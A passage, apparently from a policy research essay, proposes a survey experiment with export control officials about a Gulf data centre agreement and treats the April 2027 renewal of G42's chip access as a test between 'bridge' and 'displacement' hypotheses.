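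Researchers could also adapt the 2019 experiments by giving export control officials a description of a proposed Gulf data centre, telling half of them that the companies had signed an agreement like the IGAA, and asking all of them which duties the host government should accept. A separate question about pathogens or runaway AI agents would show whether a promise about Chinese customers also makes officials less worried about risks it doesn't cover. This would measure officials' opinions rather than their behaviour in a negotiation, but it would be cheap and would not require anyone to publish a contract.

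Outsiders may learn more at the April 2027 deadline for G42's chip access. Renewing the access and writing the RTE's controls into the approval would support the bridge hypothesis, at least for security. If Commerce instead cites those controls as the reason for requiring nothing more from G42 or the UAE, that would be the first clear public evidence of displacement.
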